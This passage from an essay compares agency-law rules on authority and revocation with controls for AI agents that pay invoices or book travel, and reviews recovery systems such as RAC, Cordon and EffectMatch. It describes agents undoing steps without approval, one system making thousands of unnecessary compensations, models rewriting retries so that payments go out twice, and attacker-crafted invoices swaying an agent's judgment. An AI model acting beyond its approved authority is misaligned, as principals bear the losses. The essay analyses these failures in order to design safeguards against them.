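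If the bookkeeper uses such a program, he is the legal agent, and the law applies to what he does with it. Agency law doesn't bind the program itself, but it can be a source of good rules for it.

### What the instructions cover

The bookkeeper's *actual authority*, meaning what the owner has allowed him to do, goes beyond her exact words. Under section 2.02 of the Third Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, an agent may do what the principal named or implied, along with anything "necessary or incidental" to achieving her objectives. The scope of this authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands her words and aims when he decides how to act.

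Open Casebook gives the example of an agent who has to drive a package across the country. He may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, because he needs it for the delivery, but not a gaming system. Similarly, the bookkeeper may look up an account number or pay the bank's usual transfer fee without asking, but he may not take out a loan in the firm's name, even if it would help pay the suppliers.

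If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context. "Settle the outstanding invoices" may therefore be a fairly precise instruction to a bookkeeper who has worked for the owner for ten years and knows that she never pays early, but a newly installed program has no such history.

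Authority for one job doesn't extend to whatever might follow from it. In *White v. Thomas*, an Arkansas case that Open Casebook also reprints, Simpson's job was to buy an entire tract of land for White. She bought it and then agreed to sell part to someone else. The court found she had no implied authority to sell, because she didn't need to resell any of the land to complete the purchase.

A single act can also have one effect that the principal authorized and another that the principal didn't. In an illustration to section 2.02, a photographer lets his business manager endorse and deposit checks, and she understands that she may not make other agreements for him. A magazine sends a check and states on the back that endorsement releases all claims. The manager may deposit the check, but under the test in section 2.02 she has no actual authority to release the photographer's claims.

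The rules are stricter when the agent has a conflict of interest. Suppose the bookkeeper wants to accept a commission from C. Under section 8.06, the owner's consent excuses this only if the bookkeeper acts in good faith, deals fairly with her and tells her the important facts. She must also consent to that specific transaction, or to a specified type of transaction that she could expect in the ordinary course of his work. Telling him to "do whatever you think best" would therefore be too vague.

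### How authority ends

The Second Restatement (1958) dealt with the lapse of time, completion of the act, specified events and other changes in four consecutive sections, 105 to 108. The Third Restatement covers them more briefly in section 3.09. Under that section, authority ends when the agent and principal agreed it would, or when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent.

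Some statutes list completion as a separate ground for ending authority. According to the Iowa Legislature's *Termination*, a power of attorney in Iowa, a document that lets one person act for another, ends once its purpose has been accomplished. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Termination of Agencies* criticized that province's statute for omitting completion and lapse of time from its list. In the invoice example, the bookkeeper's authority to pay A ends when he pays A, even though the rest of the plan is unfinished. This result doesn't require a usage count, because he can't reasonably believe the owner wants A paid twice.

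If the owner sets no deadline, the authority lasts for a reasonable time, according to the legal reference site USLegal. The bookkeeper could pay C tomorrow, but after four months he would have trouble relying on this morning's instruction.

Agents need more judgment when circumstances change. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of an agent who is told to buy silver, but the price doubles overnight before he does. The agent may reasonably infer that his authority has ended or is suspended. If it is only suspended, he might be able to buy once the price falls again. Suspended authority is more like the "hold" state in Thomas and Sandhu's model than Bhadane and colleagues' rule that a lapsed allowance never comes back.

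If the bank refuses the payment to B, that alone doesn't give the bookkeeper a reason to think the owner no longer wants C paid, but a refusal because the account is nearly empty does. He should also hold the payment to C if C's goods arrive smashed, even if the owner never mentioned their condition. In *Hot Stuff, Inc. v. Kinko's Graphic Corporation, Inc* (1995), the Arkansas Court of Appeals applied the test to the facts the agent knows or should know, so the bookkeeper can't keep his authority by not reading the delivery report.

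Under section 3.10, the owner can also revoke the authority, even if she agreed not to, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. If the bookkeeper sends B's payment at 10:14 and first learns at 10:20 that the owner has changed her mind, he had authority to send it. Similarly, the owner might pay C from her phone without telling him. Until he has reason to know about it, he may reasonably believe that C is still unpaid, so he could have actual authority to pay C again.

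### Three jobs that stopped halfway

*Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited* (Sumption, 2016), a unanimous UK Supreme Court judgment, concerned an agent whose sales were complete but whose customers hadn't yet paid. Angove's, an Australian winemaker, used D&D Wines as its agent in Britain. D&D had sold wine to two retailers and was due to collect about 875,000 Australian dollars from them when it became insolvent in April 2012. Two days later, Angove's gave notice that D&D could no longer collect the money.

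D&D's liquidators argued that its authority to collect payments had to continue because it was entitled to deduct its commission from them. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court held that the notice had ended the authority immediately. An agent's authority survives revocation only if the parties agreed that it would be irrevocable and its purpose is to secure an interest of the agent's own, such as a debt owed to him. A debt for commission already earned can qualify, but nothing in this contract provided that D&D's authority to collect would secure that debt.

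D&D still had a right to its commission, which it had earned when it made the sales. But it could no longer take that commission by collecting the full price from the retailers. Sumption thought it unlikely that Angove's had ever agreed to put 95 percent of the price (about 831,000 dollars on these invoices) at such risk to protect D&D's 5 percent (about 44,000 dollars).

Indian law explicitly protects an agent who has already taken on an obligation. In the first illustration in Indian Kanoon's *Section 204 in The Indian Contract Act, 1872* (roles added), a merchant authorizes a broker to buy 1,000 bales of cotton and pay for them with the merchant's money. The broker buys the cotton in his own name and becomes personally liable for the price, so the merchant can't revoke the broker's authority to pay. In the second illustration, the broker buys in the merchant's name and isn't personally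 liable, so the merchant can revoke that authority, as Indian Employees' *Revocation where authority has been partly exercised* confirms.

The two illustrations differ in whether revocation would leave the broker personally liable for the bill. By the same reasoning, if the owner's bookkeeper had hired a carrier in his own name to deliver C's goods, he could still use the firm's money to pay the carrier after she told him to stop, but not to pay C's invoice, since C has no claim against him personally. English law can protect an agent differently, through the law of unjust enrichment. If D&D had paid Angove's for the wine out of its own funds, it could have recovered the price from the retailers on that basis, not through any authority from Angove's.

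The Indian act applies a similar rule to guarantees, although these are not a form of agency. In an illustration published by India Code, someone guarantees another person's bills for a year, up to 5,000 rupees. The guarantor revokes the guarantee after three months, by which time the creditor has accepted 2,000 rupees of bills. He is still liable for those 2,000 rupees if the debtor defaults, but not for any later bills.

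A principal who revokes halfway through may still owe compensation. In the Arkansas case *Erskine Williams Lumber Company v. Burgess* (1923), a company had exclusive authority to sell some lumber "without unreasonable delay", but the owners sold the remaining lumber to other buyers. The court held that the authority was for a definite period and the owners couldn't revoke it. This seems to conflict with the modern rule that a principal can always revoke ordinary authority. But the parties were disputing whether the sale broke the contract, so the court may have meant only that the owners had no right to revoke without paying damages.

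### Why outsiders may still rely on the agent

Suppose the owner has told C that the bookkeeper handles the firm's payments. She dismisses him at noon but doesn't tell C. At two o'clock, he agrees to a delivery charge of 850 dollars. He no longer has actual authority, but he may still have *apparent authority*, because C reasonably believes, based on what the owner said, that he speaks for the firm. The owner may therefore have to pay. Her complaint would be against the bookkeeper, who had a duty to act only within his actual authority.

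Under section 3.11, the end of actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until it is no longer reasonable for the outsider to believe that the agent still has actual authority. But the belief must come from something the principal said or did. If C had only the bookkeeper's word that he represented the firm, the bookkeeper wouldn't have apparent authority.

Apparent authority can also bind the firm beyond a limit that the outsider doesn't know about. If the owner privately capped the delivery charge at 900 dollars, the bookkeeper has no actual authority to agree to 950. But C may still be able to hold the firm to 950 if the owner had presented the bookkeeper as the person who settles such charges and C had no reason to suspect a cap. The owner can protect the firm by telling C about the cap beforehand.

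The owner chose to work through someone else, and she can warn C more easily than C can discover her private instructions. In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley argues more generally that agency law should make principals bear the foreseeable consequences of choosing to act through agents.

To end the risk, the owner has to tell the people who might still deal with the bookkeeper. In his old treatise *The Law of Contracts*, Williston calls for direct notice to those who have dealt with the agent and general notice to everyone else. The owner would therefore have to contact A, B, C and the bank individually, but a public announcement might be enough for suppliers who have never dealt with the bookkeeper.

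The rules differ on whether outsiders need notice when the principal dies. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong treats death as an exception to the duty to notify them. Under the American Law Institute's section 3.07, however, the principal's death ends the agent's authority for outsiders only when they have notice. Similarly, under the Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances That Terminate Agency Not Coupled With Interest* (2023), death, incapacity and revocation end the agency only for people who have notice.

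### The principal's wishes and recorded conditions

Under agency law, an agent's remaining authority depends on what a reasonable agent would believe the principal still wants. An automated check tests whether recorded conditions, such as the account number and the remaining limit, still hold. Under either test, the bookkeeper or a program could ordinarily pay C, but the results can differ when something unusual happens.

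| What happens | Legal test for a human bookkeeper | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| A offers 2 percent off, but the owner approved exactly 4,000 dollars | He may probably pay 3,920, because she would want the discount | Blocks the payment and asks her |
| C's goods arrive smashed, and no recorded condition covers this | He should hold the payment | Lets the payment through |
| The owner has already paid C, but the agent has no reason to know | He may have authority to pay C again | Blocks the payment if the ledger is current |
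| The owner revokes the approval, but the news hasn't reached the agent | He still has authority | Blocks the payment if the revocation has reached the system |

The legal test can deal with events that nobody anticipated, and it can let the agent depart slightly from his instructions when the principal would obviously welcome it, which saves her some interruptions. But it depends on the agent's judgment, and a court may not decide whether he was right until years later. It took more than four years to settle whether D&D could collect the money, and the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court disagreed.

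An automated check runs before the money moves and gives the same result each time for the same facts. It doesn't depend on what the agent knows, so it can stop the duplicate payment to C even if the agent honestly believes that C is unpaid. The law protects an agent who acts in good faith without notice, partly because blaming him would be unfair. A program doesn't need that protection, so a system can make a revocation effective before the program is notified. But the revocation still has to reach the service that makes the payment, just as the owner has to notify the bank about a dismissed bookkeeper.

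The check's main disadvantage is that it misses anything nobody listed, such as the smashed goods. Bhadane and colleagues' hand-made lists of facts have the same problem. Giving a language model the legal test instead would avoid the need for a complete list, but it would let the model judge the extent of its own authority, and an attacker's invoice could influence that judgment.

A sensible compromise is to let the model's judgment narrow the authority but never widen it. If the delivery report says that C's goods are smashed, the model can hold the payment and ask the owner, even though every recorded condition is still met. But it can't raise the limit on C's delivery charge just because it thinks she would agree. A mistaken hold usually causes only a delay and perhaps a late fee. The model would still need testing on ordinary deliveries, in case it holds payments and asks her about every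 bit of minor damage.

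## What may an agent do when a step fails or its outcome is unknown?

Holding back a payment does the owner little harm as long as the agent knows that no money has moved. But suppose the agent asks the bank at 10:14 to pay supplier B 2,500 dollars, and the request times out. The bank may never have received the request, may have made the payment, or may still be processing it.

Two other situations are easier because the outcome is known. If the bank reports that it refused the payment, the step has failed. If the bank confirms the payment but the ledger is offline, the step has succeeded and only the later work is stuck. Programs often report both a refusal and a timeout as "error", but an agent that retries after either one will eventually pay someone twice, because a payment that timed out may have gone through.

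### What a timeout leaves open

Checking the account once may not show whether a payment went through. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a query can correctly show no payment while the original request is still in progress. A completed payment may also take a while to appear.

The agent therefore needs the bank to promise how long a request can take to go through and how long a completed payment can take to show up on the statement. Suppose these limits are 30 minutes and 10 minutes, and the request reached the bank at 10:14 or not at all. If the statement shows no payment at 10:30, the agent can conclude only that the bank didn't pay before 10:20. If it still shows none at 10:54, the request has failed. Without these limits, the agent can't be sure the request has failed, however long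 it waits.

Zhu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure that keeps a list, $B_t$, of every state of the world consistent with what the agent has seen by time $t$. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the list becomes

$$B_{t+1} = \{\, f(s,a) : s \in B_t,\ \text{obs}(s,a) = o \,\}$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows from $s$ after the action, and $\text{obs}(s,a)$ is what the agent would then see. The agent may take an action only if it would add no violation in any state still on the list, however unlikely that state is.

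Under this rule, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a double payment blocks a retry. That is strict, but it makes sense because the owner's approval of one payment to B doesn't give the agent authority to risk a second. If she doesn't mind the risk, perhaps because B always credits overpayments to the next invoice, she can say so in the approval.

Language models don't seem to handle these situations well by themselves. Zhu and colleagues tested two locally run models on simulated recovery problems, with 58 model-problem pairings. The models finished with proof of success in 9 of the 58 when they saw only the evidence, and in 30 when a planning program also recommended the next action. The same safety check screened every action in both conditions, so the difference is in how often the models finished the work. In a separate test of 37 cases without a language model, the planning program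 and three simpler methods each finished 28, which suggests that fixed rules may be enough. All the methods received a list of possible outcomes in advance, which a real bank doesn't supply.

### Retrying without paying twice

If the bank made the first payment but its reply was lost, a second request sends B another 2,500 dollars. An *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets a service recognize a repeated request, can prevent this. The firm's system attaches a key such as "invoice-B-2041" to the first request, and the bank records the key when it accepts the request. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank doesn't pay again. The bank has to check and record the key in one indivisible operation, as with a spending limit that several agents share.

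With a working key, the agent can safely repeat the request without knowing what happened to the first one. But services may keep keys only for a limited time. If the bank deletes them after 24 hours, a retry after that is a new payment. The bank may also answer a retry with the result of the first request, such as "paid", even if B's bank has since returned the money because the account was closed.

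A conventional program retries by sending the same request again. A language model may rewrite the request, and the key can then fail in several ways. The language model might treat the retry as a new attempt and generate a new key. If the system computes the key from the contents of the request, changing the payment note from "Invoice 2041" to "Invoice 2041, second try" produces a different key. The language model could also switch from the bank transfer to paying B by card, and the card company has no record of the bank's key. Zhu and colleagues' model requires every repeated attempt to keep its target, purpose and key, so their results don't show how often an agent would break that rule.

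The firm's system should therefore create the key once, from the approval, and save it before sending anything. The agent can ask for a retry, but the system resends the stored request. The system should also block other ways of paying the same invoice until it has confirmed the outcome of the first payment attempt.

After a definite refusal, the question is instead whether the approval covers another attempt. *Agent libOS* gives back a one-time authority only if the system can certify that the request never started. Once a request has gone out, the authority is used up. That rule is right for a timeout but seems too strict for a refusal, because the owner approved one payment and B hasn't received it. She can avoid the problem by approving "one payment, in at most three attempts today".

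### Sagas and what they can't take back

A retry tries to complete the plan. The alternative is to undo the steps that have already succeeded. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *sagas* for database transactions that run for a long time. A saga splits the transaction into smaller ones, $T_1$ to $T_n$, that each take effect separately. Each has a compensating action $C_i$ that offsets it. If the step after $T_k$ fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

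$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \dots,\ T_k,\ C_k,\ \dots,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

The reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. It then has to cancel the hotel and the flight so that the traveler doesn't pay for an incomplete trip.

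The traveler may still not be back where she started, because the airline may keep part of the fare and the seat may cost more if she tries again tomorrow. Of supplier A's three steps, the ledger entry is easy to reverse. The payment is harder, because the firm can only ask A to return the money. The agent can't take back the email once A has read it. It can send a correction, but that won't undo a shipment A has already made because of the first email.

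A compensating action can also fail or time out. If the refund request gets no reply, the firm has two unknown outcomes instead of one. Zhu and colleagues treat compensation as a separate operation with its own permissions. They don't let the agent undo a step while anything that depends on it exists or may still be on its way.

Changing the order of the steps can make compensation cheaper. Suppose a flight costs 400 dollars with no refund, a hotel can be canceled for free, and each booking succeeds 95 percent of the time. If the agent books the flight first, there is a 4.75 percent chance that the flight booking succeeds and the hotel booking fails, for an average loss of 19 dollars per trip. If it books the hotel first and the flight booking fails, it cancels the hotel and the traveler loses nothing. The step that is hardest to undo should go last, as long as the others can wait for it.

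None of this applies if the steps are separable. When the bank refuses to pay B, the owner has no reason to want A's money back. RAC doesn't distinguish separable steps from others. After a failure, it retries if the problem looks temporary, then has a language model look for an alternative tool, and finally undoes every completed step in its log. In the invoice run, it would try to reverse the payment to A because the payment to B failed.

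In one of Perera and colleagues' tests, an agent has to book unrelated flights for three people, and the third booking always fails. To pass, the agent must cancel the first two. Whether that is right depends on what the principal wants. A group that will travel together or not at all would want the cancellations, but three employees on separate errands would be annoyed to lose two good bookings. RAC passed two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of three with GPT-5.4, too few runs to compare the models.

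RAC's treatment of timeouts is also risky for payments. If RAC treats a timeout as a failure and uses another tool to do the same job, B may be paid twice. If it undoes the completed steps instead, it may miss a booking that succeeded without a reply, because it has recorded that step as failed.

### Does approval to act include approval to undo?

The argument that approval covers undoing a completed step is strongest when the steps depend on each other. If a traveler approves "both or neither", the agent can sometimes carry that out only by canceling a booking. If the plan lists the cancellation, she approved it along with everything else. Waiting for a second approval may also be expensive, because a free cancellation period can run out while she is on a plane. The legal rule that an agent may do what is necessary or incidental to the principal's aims supports the same conclusion.

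A refund or cancellation, however, is a new act with its own effects. It can trigger a fee, give up the last seat on a full flight, or upset a supplier. The traveler might prefer to keep the flight and stay with a friend. The agent in *White v. Thomas* had authority to buy land but not to resell part of it, and an agent allowed to book flights doesn't obviously have authority to cancel them. Undoing a step also requires a permission that the original step didn't, and an attacker could misuse that permission.

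Four designs for agents handle this question differently, and two of them barely address it:

| System | What it undoes | What it does after an unknown outcome | Who approves the undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAC | Every completed step with a known compensating action | May retry, try another tool, or undo earlier steps | Nobody, in the published procedure |
| Agentic Transaction | Failed work, by discarding or compensating for it | Not specified | Not specified |
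| Cordon | Local changes and messages that it hasn't released | Doesn't resend without evidence that the first attempt didn't complete | No rule given, though it records compensation |
| Agent libOS | Its own local preparations | Spends the authority and doesn't repeat the request | A future compensation function would need its own authority |

RAC gives the agent the most freedom to act. A developer can specify which tool reverses another, but otherwise a language model matches them. If RAC finds no compensating action, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which Perera and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. That assumption would be badly wrong for an email or a bank transfer, because the undo could appear complete even though the money was gone.

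Without a limit, an agent can also keep undoing steps unnecessarily. Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task in advance. In one test without a spending limit, SagaLLM got stuck in a planning loop and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, far more than anyone would knowingly approve. Perera and colleagues had to modify SagaLLM's code to run it, so the original might have behaved differently.

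In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) include in their definition that the system rolls back or compensates for a task's intermediate effects if the task doesn't meet its conditions. They tested this only on data analysis, where undoing mostly means discarding failed attempts. In one group of tasks, keeping failed attempts in the agent's workspace and memory lowered the score from 90.0 to 78.3 percent. These tests have little bearing on refunds, because a person doesn't need to approve the deletion of a failed attempt.

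*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the problem by delaying outside effects. It makes file changes in a separate copy and keeps messages in an outbox until it has checked the task as a whole. If the check fails, it discards the copy and cancels the messages. In 15 trials it left no stray file changes, whereas a common command for restoring files left a median of 73. Once a message has gone out, Cordon records what happened so that someone can deal with it. Each approval covers one action, one recipient and one period of time, so approval for a payment presumably doesn't cover a refund.

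An agent should treat an undo as a step that needs approval, and ask for that approval at the start, unless it is only discarding something that has had no outside effect. The request should state what triggers the undo, how much it may cost and when the approval expires. For the trip, it could add: "If the hotel booking is refused after I have booked the flight, cancel the flight if the fee is at most 50 dollars. Otherwise, ask me." The agent can then act quickly if the hotel refuses the booking, but it has no authority to cancel anything in situations the traveler didn't consider.

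### EffectMatch

Even a step that reports success may have done more than the owner approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database makes the change and reports success, but one of its automatic rules also creates a notification that nobody approved, and the later steps receive no information about it.

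Their system, EffectMatch, compares the changes a step actually makes with the changes that the application approved. It works in four stages:

1. Before the step runs, the application lists the lasting changes it approves. The agent may not write this list. EffectMatch ties the approval to its source, the current state of the task, the version of the plan and one use. If the firm blocks the supplier after the approval, the approval no longer works. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before the step can have any effect, so a crash can't make it available again.
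2. For databases, EffectMatch checks every route by which the step could leave a lasting change. If it can neither observe nor block one of them, the step doesn't start.
3. It runs the step in a database transaction that it holds open, records the changes, and compares them with the approved list.
4. It saves the result in a journal. Later steps that depend on this one can start only if the journal shows a match.

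If $A$ is the approved set of changes and $E$ the set that EffectMatch observed, the comparison has three possible outcomes:

$$\text{outcome} = \begin{cases} \text{exact} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E = A \\ \text{diverged} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E \neq A \\ \text{indeterminate} & \text{if the system can't show that } E \text{ is complete} \end{cases}$$

For invoice 4711, the result is "diverged". EffectMatch reverses both changes before they become permanent, so the invoice stays pending and no notification goes out.

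A bank won't hold a payment open for inspection. With outside services that allow it, EffectMatch builds the request from the approval, adds an idempotency key, and afterwards reads back what the service did. The agent never writes the request, so it can't get around the key by rewording the request. If B's payment times out and the bank's records don't show whether it went through, the outcome is indeterminate. EffectMatch then doesn't resend the request, and it blocks B's ledger entry and email. Any later retry or compensation counts as a new effect and needs new authority. When the service has definitely refused the request, this rule is again stricter than the owner needs.

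### How well EffectMatch worked

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 206 public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They ran each task three times normally, three times with one change left out and three times with one change repeated. They compared EffectMatch with running the tools directly and with a simpler system that discards the work whenever a tool reports an error. A second test used 12 of these tasks and added two more faults, a wrong value and a change to an unrelated field.

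| Test | Runs | Direct | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 206 tasks, no fault: right results saved | 618 | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| 206 tasks, change left out: wrong results saved | 618 | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| 206 tasks, change repeated: wrong results saved | 618 | 138 | 138 | 0 |
| 12 tasks, four faults: wrong results saved | 144 | 117 | 117 | 0 |

For the 206 tasks, the approved changes came from an earlier successful run. The first three rows therefore show that EffectMatch enforces a correct answer once it has one. The last row is better evidence, because the researchers worked out the approved changes for those 12 tasks from the customer's request, the initial data and the business rules. The faults produced a wrong result in 39 combinations of task and fault, and EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three runs. When the researchers switched off the comparison, all 117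 wrong results went through.

EffectMatch also allowed the 27 runs that ended with the right result despite a fault. For example, setting an order to "canceled" twice does no harm. Counting results instead of calls is still no reason to be less strict about repeated payments, because they do cause harm.

A reviewer who sees only the request can't match a check made after execution. In a separate test, the researchers built 38 pairs of steps. The steps in each pair looked identical in advance, so no reviewer could reliably let through the harmless one and stop the one with a hidden extra effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewing them beforehand, let through 8 of the 38 harmless steps and stopped 30 of the 38 harmful ones. A check after execution got all of them right.

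The test most relevant to a half-finished plan had 80 cases. The researchers arranged tasks in four patterns (a single line, one step leading to several, several steps leading to one, and a mixture) and applied four kinds of disruption to five examples of each. If EffectMatch found a problem beforehand, nothing ran. If a step failed midway, the steps completed before it stayed in place, but the failed step and everything that depended on it stopped. After these failures, two completed steps remained in each case where several steps led to one, and one remained in each case of the other patterns. EffectMatch rejected changed plans and outdated or reused approvals, and its report of what had been done matched the stored data in all 80 cases. For the invoices, A would stay paid when B fails. The published counts don't show whether an independent branch, such as the payment to C, would continue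 after the failure.

This caution can halt a run even when its data is correct. In another test, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved the right result but before it had written the journal entry. All 90 runs had the right data, but each stopped until someone could resolve it. The checks added about a millisecond on the shopping, support and travel tasks.

In these controlled tests, the business tools were local simulators, so no real money moved, and the researchers planted the faults. Every agent reached the right result in the 108 runs with live AI agents, so they show that EffectMatch can work with real agents but don't measure how many of their mistakes it would catch. A test on GitHub detected a changed title every time but couldn't reverse the change or establish who had made it.

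The biggest open question is who will write the lists of approved changes. In the 12 tasks, the answer followed from the request, and the researchers wrote the rules by hand. A small firm could probably do this for three invoices but would struggle to do it for a week of travel bookings. If the list is wrong, EffectMatch will enforce the wrong result.

### What revocation can still stop

Suppose the owner changes her mind and tells the agent to stop. What this achieves depends on how far each step has gone:

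| How far the step has gone | Payment | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet sent | The firm's system cancels it | The system deletes it from the outbox |
| Sent but not completed | Only the bank can stop it, if it offers a way to | Only the mail service can stop it, if it offers a way to |
| Delivered | The firm can ask for the money back | The firm can send a correction |

Revocation works before a step is dispatched if the system checks for it. Chen and colleagues' Cordon keeps messages in its outbox until release, and Agent libOS checks the authority again just before it contacts an outside service. A firm can lengthen this stage by, for example, holding payments in the outbox for ten minutes, which gives the owner that long to notice a mistake but delays every payment by the same amount. Revocation also has to reach any other agents involved because, as Zhou and Zhang warn, a delegated agent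 can continue after the agent that gave it the work has changed its plan.

Once a request has been sent, the effect of withdrawing approval depends on when the outside service checks authority. Some services check only when they accept a request, so a later withdrawal has no effect on it. Others check again just before they act. Zhu and colleagues note that the firm's own software can't guarantee that an accepted request will be cancelled if the service has no way to cancel it. The screen should therefore show "cancellation requested" until the bank confirms the cancellation.

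Once a step has taken effect, the agent can only compensate for it, for example by canceling a booking, and that needs its own approval. If the owner says "stop" after the agent has booked a flight but before it has booked the hotel, she may want the flight canceled or may want everything left as it is. The agent should ask her which she means and make no more changes in the meantime, not even a cancellation she approved earlier.

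If the owner revokes the agent's authority while B's payment is unresolved, the agent should lose the ability to pay but still be able to read the bank's records, so that it can find out whether the money was sent. It should not keep that access if she suspects that someone has hijacked it.

### Rules for stopping, retrying, continuing and asking

1. Establish whether the step failed, succeeded or has an unknown outcome. If an error message doesn't make this clear, treat the outcome as unknown.
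2. After a definite failure, retry only if the cause is temporary, the facts behind the approval still hold, and the approval allows another attempt. "Service busy" usually qualifies, but "account closed" doesn't.
3. After an unknown outcome, look it up first. Repeat the stored request only while its original key is valid. Don't use a new key or another payment method. If the service's time limits later prove that the request failed, follow rule 2.
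4. Hold every step that depends on the unresolved one.
5. Continue an independent step only if it would be allowed whatever happened to the unresolved one. If the account has 6,000 dollars left after the payment to A, the agent can pay C 3,500, because the other 2,500 covers B. If only 5,000 dollars are left, C has to wait.
6. If one of a group of interdependent steps becomes impossible, don't start the others. Undo completed ones only if the principal approved that undo and its cost.
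7. Ask the principal if the evidence can't settle the outcome, if the next action needs new authority, or if waiting would close off an option. Ask early enough for the answer to matter. If free cancellation of the flight ends at six, the question should reach her well before then, and it should tell her that the agent will keep the flight if she doesn't reply.
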